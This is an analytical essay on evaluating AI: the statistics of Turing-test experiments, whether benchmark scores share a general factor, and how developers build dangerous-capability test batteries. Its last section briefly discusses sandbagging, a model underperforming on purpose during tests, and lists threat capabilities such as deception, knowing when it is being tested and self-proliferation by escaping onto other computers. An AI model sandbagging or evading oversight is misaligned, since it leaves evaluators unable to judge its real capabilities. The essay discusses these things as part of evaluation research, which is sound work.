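An experimenter who wants a pass is therefore more likely to get one by running fewer games. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which judges recognised ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten. If ChatGPT-4 had won one more game, it would have passed. The experiment's author put its probability of passing at 0.98%, but this figure is the probability that judges would be right in exactly nine games out of ten by guessing.

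At the other extreme, more than 1.5 million people played an online game in which they chatted with a hidden partner for two minutes. Wellyanto and colleagues report that players were right in 60% of their games against bots. The bots therefore passed as human in 40% of those games, close to GPT-4.5's 42%. The formats differ, since these players talked to only one partner at a time, but with so many games, chance can't explain why the bots fell short of 50%.

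Jones and Bergen knew about this problem and included ELIZA partly to deal with it. If the judges had been guessing, or if the set-up had been too crude to distinguish humans from machines, ELIZA would also have won about half its games. Its low win rate shows that the experiment could detect a large difference, but it might still miss a small one. A machine with a true win rate of 42%, for example, would fail a 76-game test only a little over a third of the time.

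In an equivalence test, the experimenter assumes that the machine's win rate differs meaningfully from a human's unless the data show otherwise. The experimenter chooses in advance the largest difference that would not matter. If that margin is ten percentage points, any true win rate between 40% and 60% counts as equivalent to a human's. The experimenter then calculates a 90% confidence interval around the observed win rate, and the machine passes only if the whole interval falls within that range.

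For 32 wins in 76 games, the interval runs from about 33% to 51%. The result doesn't show that the machine is equivalent to a human, because the interval extends well below 40%, or that it is worse, because the interval includes 50%. Seventy-six games were too few to tell. Llama's result with the students, 49 wins in 108 games even with the persona, is inconclusive for the same reason.

GPT-4.5 with its persona would fail a strict equivalence test because its interval, 68% to 77%, is too far above 50%. The judges did distinguish it from people, but they usually took it for the human, so anyone who knew this could reverse their verdicts and identify the machine 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that some real people also come across as more human than others, so a machine that seems more human than most has not failed. If they are right, only the lower limit matters, and GPT-4.5 with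 its persona passes the equivalence test easily. So do GPT-5 and Llama in the 15-minute games, where their intervals start at about 53% and 49%.

That standard requires more games. A machine with a true win rate of exactly 50% would need about 155 games to have an 80% chance of clearing the lower limit, and four times as many if the margin were five points. Wellyanto and colleagues had only 20 rounds in their test of a harder game, in which a system imitates one particular person whom the judge knows. Judges chose the real person over the system in 13 of them. Under the usual rule the system's seven wins would count as a pass, but the researchers say only that 20 rounds are too few to distinguish the result from chance.

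### Why other experiments reached other verdicts

Temtsin and colleagues set out to follow Turing's instructions more closely than anyone had before. They put the judge and the other players in separate rooms at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, let everyone practise with the chat software, and set no time limit. They also ran the game between a man and a woman, which supplies the comparison that Turing's own criterion requires. There were 37 games of each kind. Judges misidentified the man and the woman in 21 games, or 57%, which with so few games is compatible with guessing. This suggests that 50% is a reasonable substitute for Turing's benchmark. The machine, GPT-4-Turbo, fooled one judge out of 37 and fails by any standard. (A small experiment can establish a fail this lopsided, even though it could not establish a pass.)

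Segersven and Henttonen expected a fail too. They reasoned that models have seen relatively little Finnish, that everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language, and that many Finns already use AI. Each judge's question went to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2, and the judge saw the two answers together. Across 36 games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong, and in three the judge was too unsure for the verdict to count. They had said in advance that they would count a result not significantly different from chance as a pass. With so few games, the figures are also compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time, so this pass is much less secure than GPT-4.5's.

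The Finnish judges also show how a pass can depend on what people believe about AI. They often took colloquial language as a sign of a human. Judges gave this reason in 23 question-and-answer exchanges and were right in only two. Language has usually been the best clue for catching people who imitate members of another social group, but it misled these judges because they underestimated the model's command of informal Finnish. Judges who knew more about current models might have failed the same model.

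A third experiment produced a more extreme failure than the one in New Zealand. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) had judges question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo by phone app for up to 20 exchanges, and the judges were right every time. But other judges, who only read finished conversations and could not choose the topic or question a speaker further about a weak answer, recognised the AI speakers as AI just 47% of the time. In that part of the study, a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 imitated people better than most of the other models.

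Set side by side, the live experiments look like this:

| Experiment | Machine | Style or identity in the prompt | Length | Machine taken for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, both groups | GPT-4.5 | Young introvert, slang | Up to 5 minutes | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen, online | GPT-5 | Young introvert, slang | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | Casual, written by the model | No limit | 44% (8% undecided) |
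| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Formal, up to two sentences | No limit | 3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Random personal profile | 1 to 20 exchanges | 0% |

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that time limits explain the earlier passes, but the evidence for this is poor. Their judges took 14 minutes on average, and they point out that a machine can use up a fixed period by giving long answers. In their own experiment, however, game length had no significant effect on whether the judge was right. Jones and Bergen's longer games lasted 15 minutes, more than the New Zealand median of 12, and the machines still passed. The Finnish sessions had no limit and took 30 to 100 minutes, though people spent part of that time answering questions themselves.

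The prompt is a more likely explanation. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to use formal language, which is close to the opposite of the slang persona. They also told it to pause before answering, as a person would. A model that only produces text has no direct way to pause, so unless their software added a delay, as Jones and Bergen's did, the speed of its replies may have revealed that it was a machine.

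The model probably mattered too, since GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo are both older than GPT-4.5, but age probably doesn't explain all of the difference. In an earlier and easier test with a single hidden player, which Jones and Bergen cite, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time, both with a persona. In the three-party games, GPT-4o had no persona and was taken for a human 21% of the time. Nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the model and how much to its instructions until someone tests GPT-4-Turbo with the slang persona in the New Zealand rooms, and GPT-5 with the formal prompt.

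### Six kinds of imitation

All of these experiments test imitation through conversation. Zhang and colleagues divided imitation into six tasks. Three involve language: captioning an image, naming a word that another word brings to mind, and holding a conversation. The other three involve vision and, according to the D3 Institute at Harvard, consist of naming the main colour in a scene, naming three objects in it, and producing a sequence of eye movements like a person's. The first version of the study used answers from 549 people and 26 AI systems in 25,650 tests. A later version has 636 people, 37 systems and 72,191 tests.

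In the first version, the researchers gave each language task a detectability score, the average of the rates at which judges correctly identified human and AI answers. A score of 0.5 means judges could not tell them apart, and 1.0 means they always could. The scores were 0.57 for captions, 0.53 for word associations and 0.57 for conversations that the judges only read. All are close to a pass, but results varied widely between systems. Judges recognised 60% of the captions by the model ClipCap as AI, but only 37% of those by BLIP.

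In the three language tasks, BLIP was the most convincing at captions, a version of GPT-3 at word associations, and a chatbot called Blenderbot at conversation. Mostly different systems took part in each task, so the results don't rank systems on imitation overall. They do show that being good at one kind of imitation doesn't guarantee being good at another, and that even imitation is easier to understand from several results than from one.

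The result here also depended on the judge. Simple machine-learning programs that the researchers trained as judges recognised AI answers much better than people did. So answers that pass with a human judge can still differ from human answers in ways a program can detect.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their imitation results with the standard scores that researchers use to rate AI performance and found almost no correlation. Those scores don't measure dangerous capabilities, so the comparison doesn't show how well an imitation test would track them. But in a task as narrow as captioning, one might have expected the most capable systems to also be the best imitators. A tester who learns that a model's captions pass for human ones still has to check whether they describe the picture correctly.

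## Is general AI capability one quantity that a single test could track?

A single test could replace a battery if AI abilities rose and fell together. A developer who knew that models good at mathematics were always equally good at virology and at writing exploits could run only the mathematics test. To find out whether abilities are linked in this way, researchers collect many models' scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) and apply factor analysis, a method psychologists developed for human intelligence tests.

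### Finding a common dimension in a table of scores

Suppose five models take three tests and get these (invented) scores:

| Model | Virology | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 40 |

The three tests rank the models in nearly the same order. Correlation measures this agreement, with 1 for scores that rise together perfectly and 0 for scores that are unrelated. Virology has a correlation of 0.9 with both coding and mathematics, and the correlation between coding and mathematics is 0.8.

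Principal component analysis is the simplest way to look for a common dimension. It rescales the three tests to give them the same average and spread, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. Here the best weights are 0.59 for virology and 0.57 each for coding and mathematics, so this first component is close to a plain average. It accounts for 91% of the variation in the table. With many models and three unrelated tests, the figure would be about a third. The second component accounts for another 7% and is the difference between a model's coding and mathematics scores.

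Factor analysis assumes that each score has one part it shares with other tests and another part specific to that test, including measurement error. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis treats all variation as shared, including error. The percentages of variation that the two methods report are therefore shares of different totals. With either method, if one dimension accounts for much of the variation across many tests, researchers call it a general factor. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for human abilities in 1904.

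Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, so researchers need a rule for deciding which components to keep. A common rule is parallel analysis, which keeps a component only if it is larger than almost all of those found in random tables of the same size.

### How much of the variation lies along one dimension

Studies of real models usually find one dominant dimension. The largest here is by Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, with 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, has complete scores for only 19. The most careful is by Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, who fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before analysing 96 model configurations. (A configuration is a model at one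 setting, such as high reasoning effort, so the same model can appear more than once.)

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation on the first dimension | What else the study found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | A weaker factor for knowledge, reading and writing |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% | No second factor |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | No second factor by parallel analysis |
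| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | A second component with 7%, too small to keep |

According to Krakauer, the first component typically accounts for only 40–60% of the variance in human test-takers' scores. On these figures, a single dimension accounts for much more of the variation among AI models than among people.

One reason is that the samples mix models of very different ages. If children aged 5 to 15 took a set of school tests, the results would also show an enormous general factor, because the older children would do better at everything. That factor wouldn't help predict which of two 15-year-olds is better at French. In the invented table, the correlation between virology and mathematics likewise drops from 0.9 to 0.5 when only the best three models are included.

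Release date accounts for about half of the variation in models' scores on Zhu's first factor. He tried to remove the effect of age by subtracting from each benchmark the part that release date predicts. The first factor's share of the common variation then fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but his sample was small enough that the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to 33 percentage points. Counting each model only once, he found a drop of 24 points. Kearns had earlier made a similar correction for model size, which Zhu reports lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. A general factor remained after each correction, even though both also removed some real progress, since newer and larger models are better partly because developers have learned how to make them better.

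Krakauer thinks the general factor may be splitting. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% from September 2024, when developers began releasing models specialised in reasoning. He suggests that a second dimension has appeared, separating long chains of reasoning from broad recall. The idea is plausible, but the last figure comes from four models, which he says is too few to confirm it. With four models, the first component would explain around 60% of the variance on average by chance, even if the four tests were unrelated.

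The number of dimensions also depends on the rule for counting them. Zhu describes one earlier study that found three factors across 29 AI models and another that found eight across 60. The second study used a more permissive rule than parallel analysis. Even where one factor dominates, it may not be enough to explain the scores. Ilić and Gignac found that a statistical model with a single factor fitted their data poorly, and they had to add the factor for knowledge, reading and writing.

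### Epoch's index and what it leaves out

The research organisation Epoch AI has turned the general factor into a published number. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 39 benchmarks into one figure for each model. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who place models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is

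1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 130 should score 12%. Epoch chooses the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. This lets it compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

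The index's formula determines the size of its units, so equal gaps in score may not be equal gaps in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The index is therefore better at ranking models than at measuring how far apart they are.

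Because each model has only one value of *C*, the formula cannot represent a model that is strong in one field and weak in another. To measure how much variation a single value misses, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the underlying scores. The first component accounts for about half of the variation, less than in any of the studies above. The figure may be lower because the benchmarks are more varied, including video, computer-aided design and a factory-building game, and because Epoch estimated many missing scores from those of similar models.

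A second component was of borderline significance. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work in a simulated company, but comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 last. Epoch infers that Claude's profile is deliberate, since Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding.

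The analysis ends with two possible explanations for the general factor, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers can afford to build them. Both worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores. Epoch considers the Claude component slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' spending on specialised training data stronger evidence.

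The difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on one test. If a developer had a reason to build a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at everything else, they could do so in the contingent world but hardly in the deep world.

### How often one score would mislead

Even if the pattern holds, one score predicts another only approximately. Zhu measured the accuracy of such predictions by hiding the scores from one benchmark at a time and predicting them from the other eleven. He did this mainly for four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as professional assignments or jobs at a computer terminal. The average of the other eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, while release timing and model size alone accounted for 46%.

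Replacing the average with three separate factors raised the figure from 77% to 81%. Most of the other benchmarks also improved, so the full set of scores contains information that one overall grade loses. The gain is small, though, and depends on the prediction method. Methods based on decision trees, which fitted these data less well, did better with the single average.

For a safety decision, it matters how often such a prediction would put a model on the wrong side of a cutoff. A share of 77% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and a developer uses the average to guess which models are in the top half on the hidden benchmark, about one guess in six will be wrong (exactly, arccos 0.88 divided by π). Most of the mistakes will be about models close to the cutoff, for which a developer most needs a test.

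That error rate is for an average of eleven tests, and two individual tests agree less well. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories). At 0.73, nearly one guess in four would be wrong. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks covering many years with few models will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. For models released in the same month, the error rate is probably higher.

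### Why the next model may not fit the pattern

These correlations all describe existing models, but a developer has to decide about a model that nobody has tested. If a sixth model, F, joined the invented table with the same scores as model A, 20 in coding and 10 in mathematics, the pattern would suggest that F would also score about 30 in virology. But if F's developer had trained it mostly on biology papers and laboratory protocols, it could score 70. A coding test used as the only check would then place F at the bottom of the table, even though its virology score tied for the highest.

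Psychologists can rely on the human general factor partly because tomorrow's test-takers come from the same population as today's. Krakauer explains why this doesn't hold for AI. Each model is an attempt to improve on earlier ones, so models are not independent draws from a fixed population. Models learn from overlapping internet text, which could make their scores rise together even without a shared underlying ability. Developers also train models to do well on known benchmarks, and researchers design new benchmarks knowing what current models can do. If developers change what they train for, the correlations between scores may change too.

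Some AI systems are already specialised. Epoch AI notes that DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, and OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 is built for the life sciences. In Krakauer's data, coding scores were almost unrelated to scores on a difficult test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.04, though few models had taken both. These examples don't show that the general factor is an illusion. It is a reasonable first guess for most of today's leading models, because the companies that make them try to make them good at everything. It is least reliable for specialised models, such as those a developer of biology tools might build.

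Another limitation is that none of Zhu's twelve benchmarks measures help with a biological weapon. They cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, following instructions and paid work. A general factor extracted from them may predict dangerous capabilities well, but the correlations among these benchmarks can't establish that. Establishing it requires testing the same models for dangerous capabilities and comparing the results.

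Testers can measure several abilities without treating each benchmark as a separate ability. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues rate each task by how much it demands of various kinds of reasoning and knowledge. A system's results across many rated tasks then show what level of each demand it can handle. Suppose planning a certain experiment needs a lot of specialist knowledge but only moderate reasoning. A system with strong reasoning and weak knowledge would probably fail, while one with the opposite profile might succeed, even if both had the same overall grade. Testers can use these profiles to predict performance on new tasks, which Zhou and colleagues say is hard to do with ordinary benchmarks. The method depends on whether testers have included the demands that matter, and it still requires many questions.

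### Does the imitation test follow the common dimension?

The imitation test could serve as even a rough measure of the general factor only if its results rose with general capability, and the experiments so far suggest that they rise weakly at best.

GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 405B had nearly equal win rates in the 15-minute games. Meta presented Llama as a competitor to GPT-4 and GPT-4o when it released the model in July 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after developers had started training models to reason at length before answering. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% on a ten-part test of general intelligence. If Llama would have scored close to GPT-4 on that test, the judges rated two systems about equally human even though they were some 30 points apart in capability.

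Other comparisons support the same conclusion. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, and giving GPT-4.5 a persona improved its results more than moving from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 did.

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison between how well systems imitate people and how they score on standard measures, and found almost no correlation. However, they tested only image captions written by five systems. ClipCap and GIT were about equally hard to tell from people, although their captions differed in quality. GIT wrote better captions than BLIP, but BLIP imitated people better. Five systems and one task are too few to establish whether the same is true of conversation.

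The imitation test probably separates programs of 1966 from those of 2025, since no program from ELIZA's time could have matched GPT-4.5's win rate under any instructions. But such a coarse measure is of little use to a developer comparing this year's model with last year's.

### Has general intelligence arrived?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues, the scholars best known for counting a pass as evidence of general intelligence, don't rely on it alone. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), they argue that current language models already have artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They start from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They require breadth across subjects and depth within them, but not perfection, since no person is good at everything.

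Their evidence comes in three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for UC San Diego. The lowest is the Turing-test level, consisting of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any humans make either. Chen and his co-authors think that leading models have reached the first two tiers and that the third is unnecessary. "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates", they write, in a passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

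So even the case for AGI rests on something like a battery. If conversation settled the question, the expert tier would be redundant.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that no number of test results would be enough. They define general intelligence as flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and say that developers can train for any fixed set of tests, including Turing's. They also argue that very different processes can produce similar answers. In one study they cite, language models and people usually reached the same verdict on whether a news source was reliable. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people often withheld judgement, but the models tended to give a confident answer.

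Some of their evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but productivity depends on how firms adopt a technology as well as what it can do. They also say that current systems struggle with long tasks, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into Zero Energy, a task that took it over five hours.

The main disagreement is about what we can infer from good behaviour on tests. Chen and his co-authors point out that we credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, replies that knowing a speaker is human is part of the evidence we use to judge the speaker's intelligence. He compares this to a shopper who can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but who could no longer rely on a glance if she learned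 that many people were making convincing fakes.

We can accept Maudlin's point about evidence without deciding whether machines are intelligent. People's abilities come in familiar combinations. Someone who discusses virology like a specialist has almost certainly studied it for years, and we have a fair idea of what else such a person can and can't do. With a new kind of system, we don't know which abilities go together, so the same conversation supports fewer conclusions about its other abilities.

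Hendrycks and colleagues measure the combination directly. They define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading account of how human abilities divide up. Their battery has ten components, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 has full marks in two components but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience, which a short conversation would hardly test.

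The component scores are also a small check on whether abilities rise together. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total rose by 30 points, but three of the ten components didn't change, and another three accounted for 19 of the 30 points. This is only one pair of models, but they come from the same company two years apart, so one would expect every component to improve.

Batteries also involve arbitrary choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accepts that the human theory fixes the list of abilities, but notes that researchers still choose how to adapt the tests to machines, weight the components and combine them. The way the scores are combined can decide the result. One standard way to average GPT-5's ten scores is to multiply them together and take the tenth root, but its zero for memory would then reduce its total from 57% to zero. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues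 (2026), at Google DeepMind, also divide general intelligence into ten faculties and propose measuring a system on them. Two teams can both choose ten faculties but define them differently, so their overall scores might not match.

Metaculus, a site where people forecast when AGI will arrive, avoids having to weight different tests by requiring a system to pass every one. For its main AGI question, a single system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial imitation test that allows images and audio as well as text. It must also assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a broad academic benchmark and 90% on average, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. A second question, about "weakly general" AI, combines an easier imitation test with a language puzzle, a school mathematics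 exam and an old video game.

Under these rules, a system must pass the imitation test to qualify, but passing it is not enough. French's objection therefore applies in full. A machine that built the car and answered every question could still fail because its opinions about breakfast cereals revealed that it was not human.

In August 2026, a group led by José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València argued in *Science* that focusing on whether AI has reached or overtaken the human level repeats the logic of the Turing test, according to Europa Press' *El futuro de la IA*. The group rejects the idea of a single ladder leading up to human intelligence and beyond, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. It argues that testers should ask whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular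 role. It also wants them to study how working with AI changes people's thinking and whether a particular use of it benefits society.

To act on a profile, someone still has to decide how strong a system must be in each ability, such as virology, before its developer restricts it. The group's proposal doesn't set these thresholds. But it fits the evidence that the general factor predicts most of a typical model's scores and can still fail to predict the one that matters for a decision. Hernández-Orallo (2020) recalls that twenty years earlier he had called for tests that were "non-Boolean, factorial, non-anthropomorphic, computational and meaningful". "Non-Boolean" means that the result should be more than a yes or no, and "factorial" means that the test should measure each ability separately.

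## How is a dangerous-capability battery built, and why is it in parts?

The designers of a dangerous-capability battery start from a harm, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues built their battery from a theory of human abilities. Before writing the tests, the designers work out how the harm could come about, which steps an AI system could make easier, and how good the system would have to be at those steps before its developer should restrict it. OpenAI did this for cyberattacks in August and September 2026, while deciding how to release GPT-6 Astra.

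### Nine capabilities and a rule of thumb

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for such batteries. Its authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. The paper concerns harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable upheaval such as a war between states. It lists nine capabilities that could contribute to such harm: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (such as a model knowing when it is being tested) and self-proliferation (including escaping onto other computers and earning the money to run there).

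Their description of deception includes the ability to impersonate a human effectively, so an imitation test could be one component of the battery. It would test part of one of the nine capabilities.

Few tests of this kind existed in 2023. ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Other testers had examined whether GPT-4 could carry out cyber operations or buy certain chemical compounds. Google DeepMind was working on a game called Make-me-say, in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word.

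Shevlane and colleagues separated what a model can do from what it tends to do. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its "capability profile" would be enough for extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it pursues goals its developer did not intend. The whole profile matters because the worst scenarios combine several capabilities, and a user can sometimes supply one that the model lacks. For example, a model that writes excellent exploits but cannot persuade anyone to open an attachment is still useful to a gang with a good con artist. Averaging its exploit and persuasion scores would make it look mediocre.

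Developers soon wrote policies around such tests. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its policy to September 2023. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 and was, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the third leading AI company to adopt such a policy.

### From a harm to the steps that matter

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for the capabilities that the company tracks most closely. OpenAI must be able to trace a plausible path from the capability to a harm, and to find or build tests that accurately track the risk. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in that way with the tools of 2021. It must also either take effect immediately or be impossible to remedy.

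OpenAI decided that three areas meet all five conditions: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It put autonomous replication, which is close to what Shevlane and colleagues call self-proliferation, on a separate list of research topics, along with nuclear and radiological threats. Under the condition about testing, a serious danger can stay out of the main battery because nobody yet knows how to measure it.

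The next step is the threat model. OpenAI has two for cyberattacks. In the milder one, an AI model removes bottlenecks that now limit criminals, and familiar kinds of attack become much more common. In the more severe one, a single person uses previously unknown flaws to hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own.

Designers then divide the attack into steps. Shevlane and colleagues name four skills under cyber-offence: discovering a flaw, writing code to exploit it, making good decisions once inside a network, and evading detection by people and software. Help matters most at a step where skilled people are scarce. Plenty of criminals can write a convincing email, but very few can find an unknown flaw in a well-protected browser and turn it into a working exploit, so a model that could do this would enable attacks they couldn't carry out before. In its *Frontier Safety Framework*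 (2026), Google DeepMind similarly identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each "critical capability level" as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm.

People can disagree about which step is the bottleneck, and the answer changes the whole battery. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors in general. Now it must be able to substitute for scarce world-leading specialists, of whom Anthropic supposes there may be hundreds. Anthropic says the revision tracks the threat more closely. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi replies that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and presumes that a shortage of such specialists is the only obstacle that matters.

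thezvi is right that it is harder to reach. Whether it is worse depends on what actually stops a well-funded team from making such a weapon. If months of failed experiments stop them as often as a missing specialist does, a model that shortened those months would be dangerous without replacing anyone, and testers who were looking for a replacement specialist might overlook it.

A battery also covers only the threats someone has thought of. Shevlane and colleagues list this among its main limitations and expect it to matter most for highly capable models, which may find strategies no designer imagined. A judge in an imitation test can ask anything, which is in principle an advantage here, but Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk.

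### Testing one step and testing the whole attack

OpenAI's tests of Astra moved from single steps towards complete attacks. *Path to Astra* (2026) begins with ExploitBench, a component test in which a model develops exploits for flaws that are already public. Astra scored 100%. Because the flaws were old and the model might have been trained on them, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws made public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far less text. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in one of its exploits.

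Neither test could show on its own that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, because both used flaws that were already public. OpenAI therefore had experts lead a further assessment. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and linked them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

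These results come much closer to the threshold than a perfect score on ExploitBench does, but they don't quite match its wording. The announcement describes one browser and one operating system, while the threshold requires unknown flaws in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI had to infer that a model able to break these two could break many others. That inference seems reasonable, since both are among the kinds of software that defenders work hardest to protect.

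Component tests are useful even if complete attacks are what matter, because testers can repeat them easily, grade them by computer, and see progress in them before any model can complete an attack. Shevlane and colleagues want batteries to include a wide range of difficulty for this reason. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed at the simulated network Zero Energy, the failures alone didn't show whether it had got stuck at the first step or the last.

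Each test in a battery is also assigned to a particular threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a virology test called VCT under CB-1, the company's label for the lower of its two chemical and biological thresholds. Testers who want to challenge the verdict on CB-1 therefore know which results to examine.

### Getting the model's best performance

An attacker will keep trying until something works, so testers have to allow repeated attempts too. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 10% of its attempts. If an attacker can run it ten times and check each result, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A tester who allowed only one attempt would greatly underestimate what the attacker could do with the model. Repetition helps less in biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

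In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing under its policy and admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques. In some cases testers had not sampled several answers and kept the best (best-of-N), and in others they had not prompted the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the results were far too low. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed how much step-by-step prompting improved its performance. Even careful testers running a battery on GPT-3 at its release would have missed that improvement.

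METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers' policies with provisions on accountability but only seven that cover elicitation.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If testers can't overcome it, OpenAI's framework suggests using a conservative upper estimate of what the model could do without sandbagging.

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level to flag models that might reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the threshold, the company examines how close it is to the critical level and plans a response. Deciding how wide a margin to leave is difficult. Anthropic's early policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but the company later conceded that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

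How much effort testers need to put into elicitation depends on the capability. Google DeepMind writes that outsiders may try much harder to misuse a model than the company does when assessing the risk, so its misuse tests must err on the side of caution. But it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort than Google into using AI for AI research. For that capability, it can use its own researchers' progress as evidence alongside test scores, whereas nobody could responsibly assess a biological threat by waiting to see how much progress people make with it.

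### Comparing the model with people

A high score in virology doesn't by itself mean that a model adds to the danger, because its users might have managed just as well with a textbook. OpenAI's High threshold in biology therefore concerns what a model adds for a novice who already has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel weapons. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI.

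A fixed baseline prevents a threshold from rising unnoticed. If testers compared each model only with its predecessor, ten small improvements could add up to a great danger without any of them looking significant. But a fixed baseline becomes unrealistic over time, because few novices in 2026 would be working with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind deals with this later, when it decides how much risk to accept. It may then consider that other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards.

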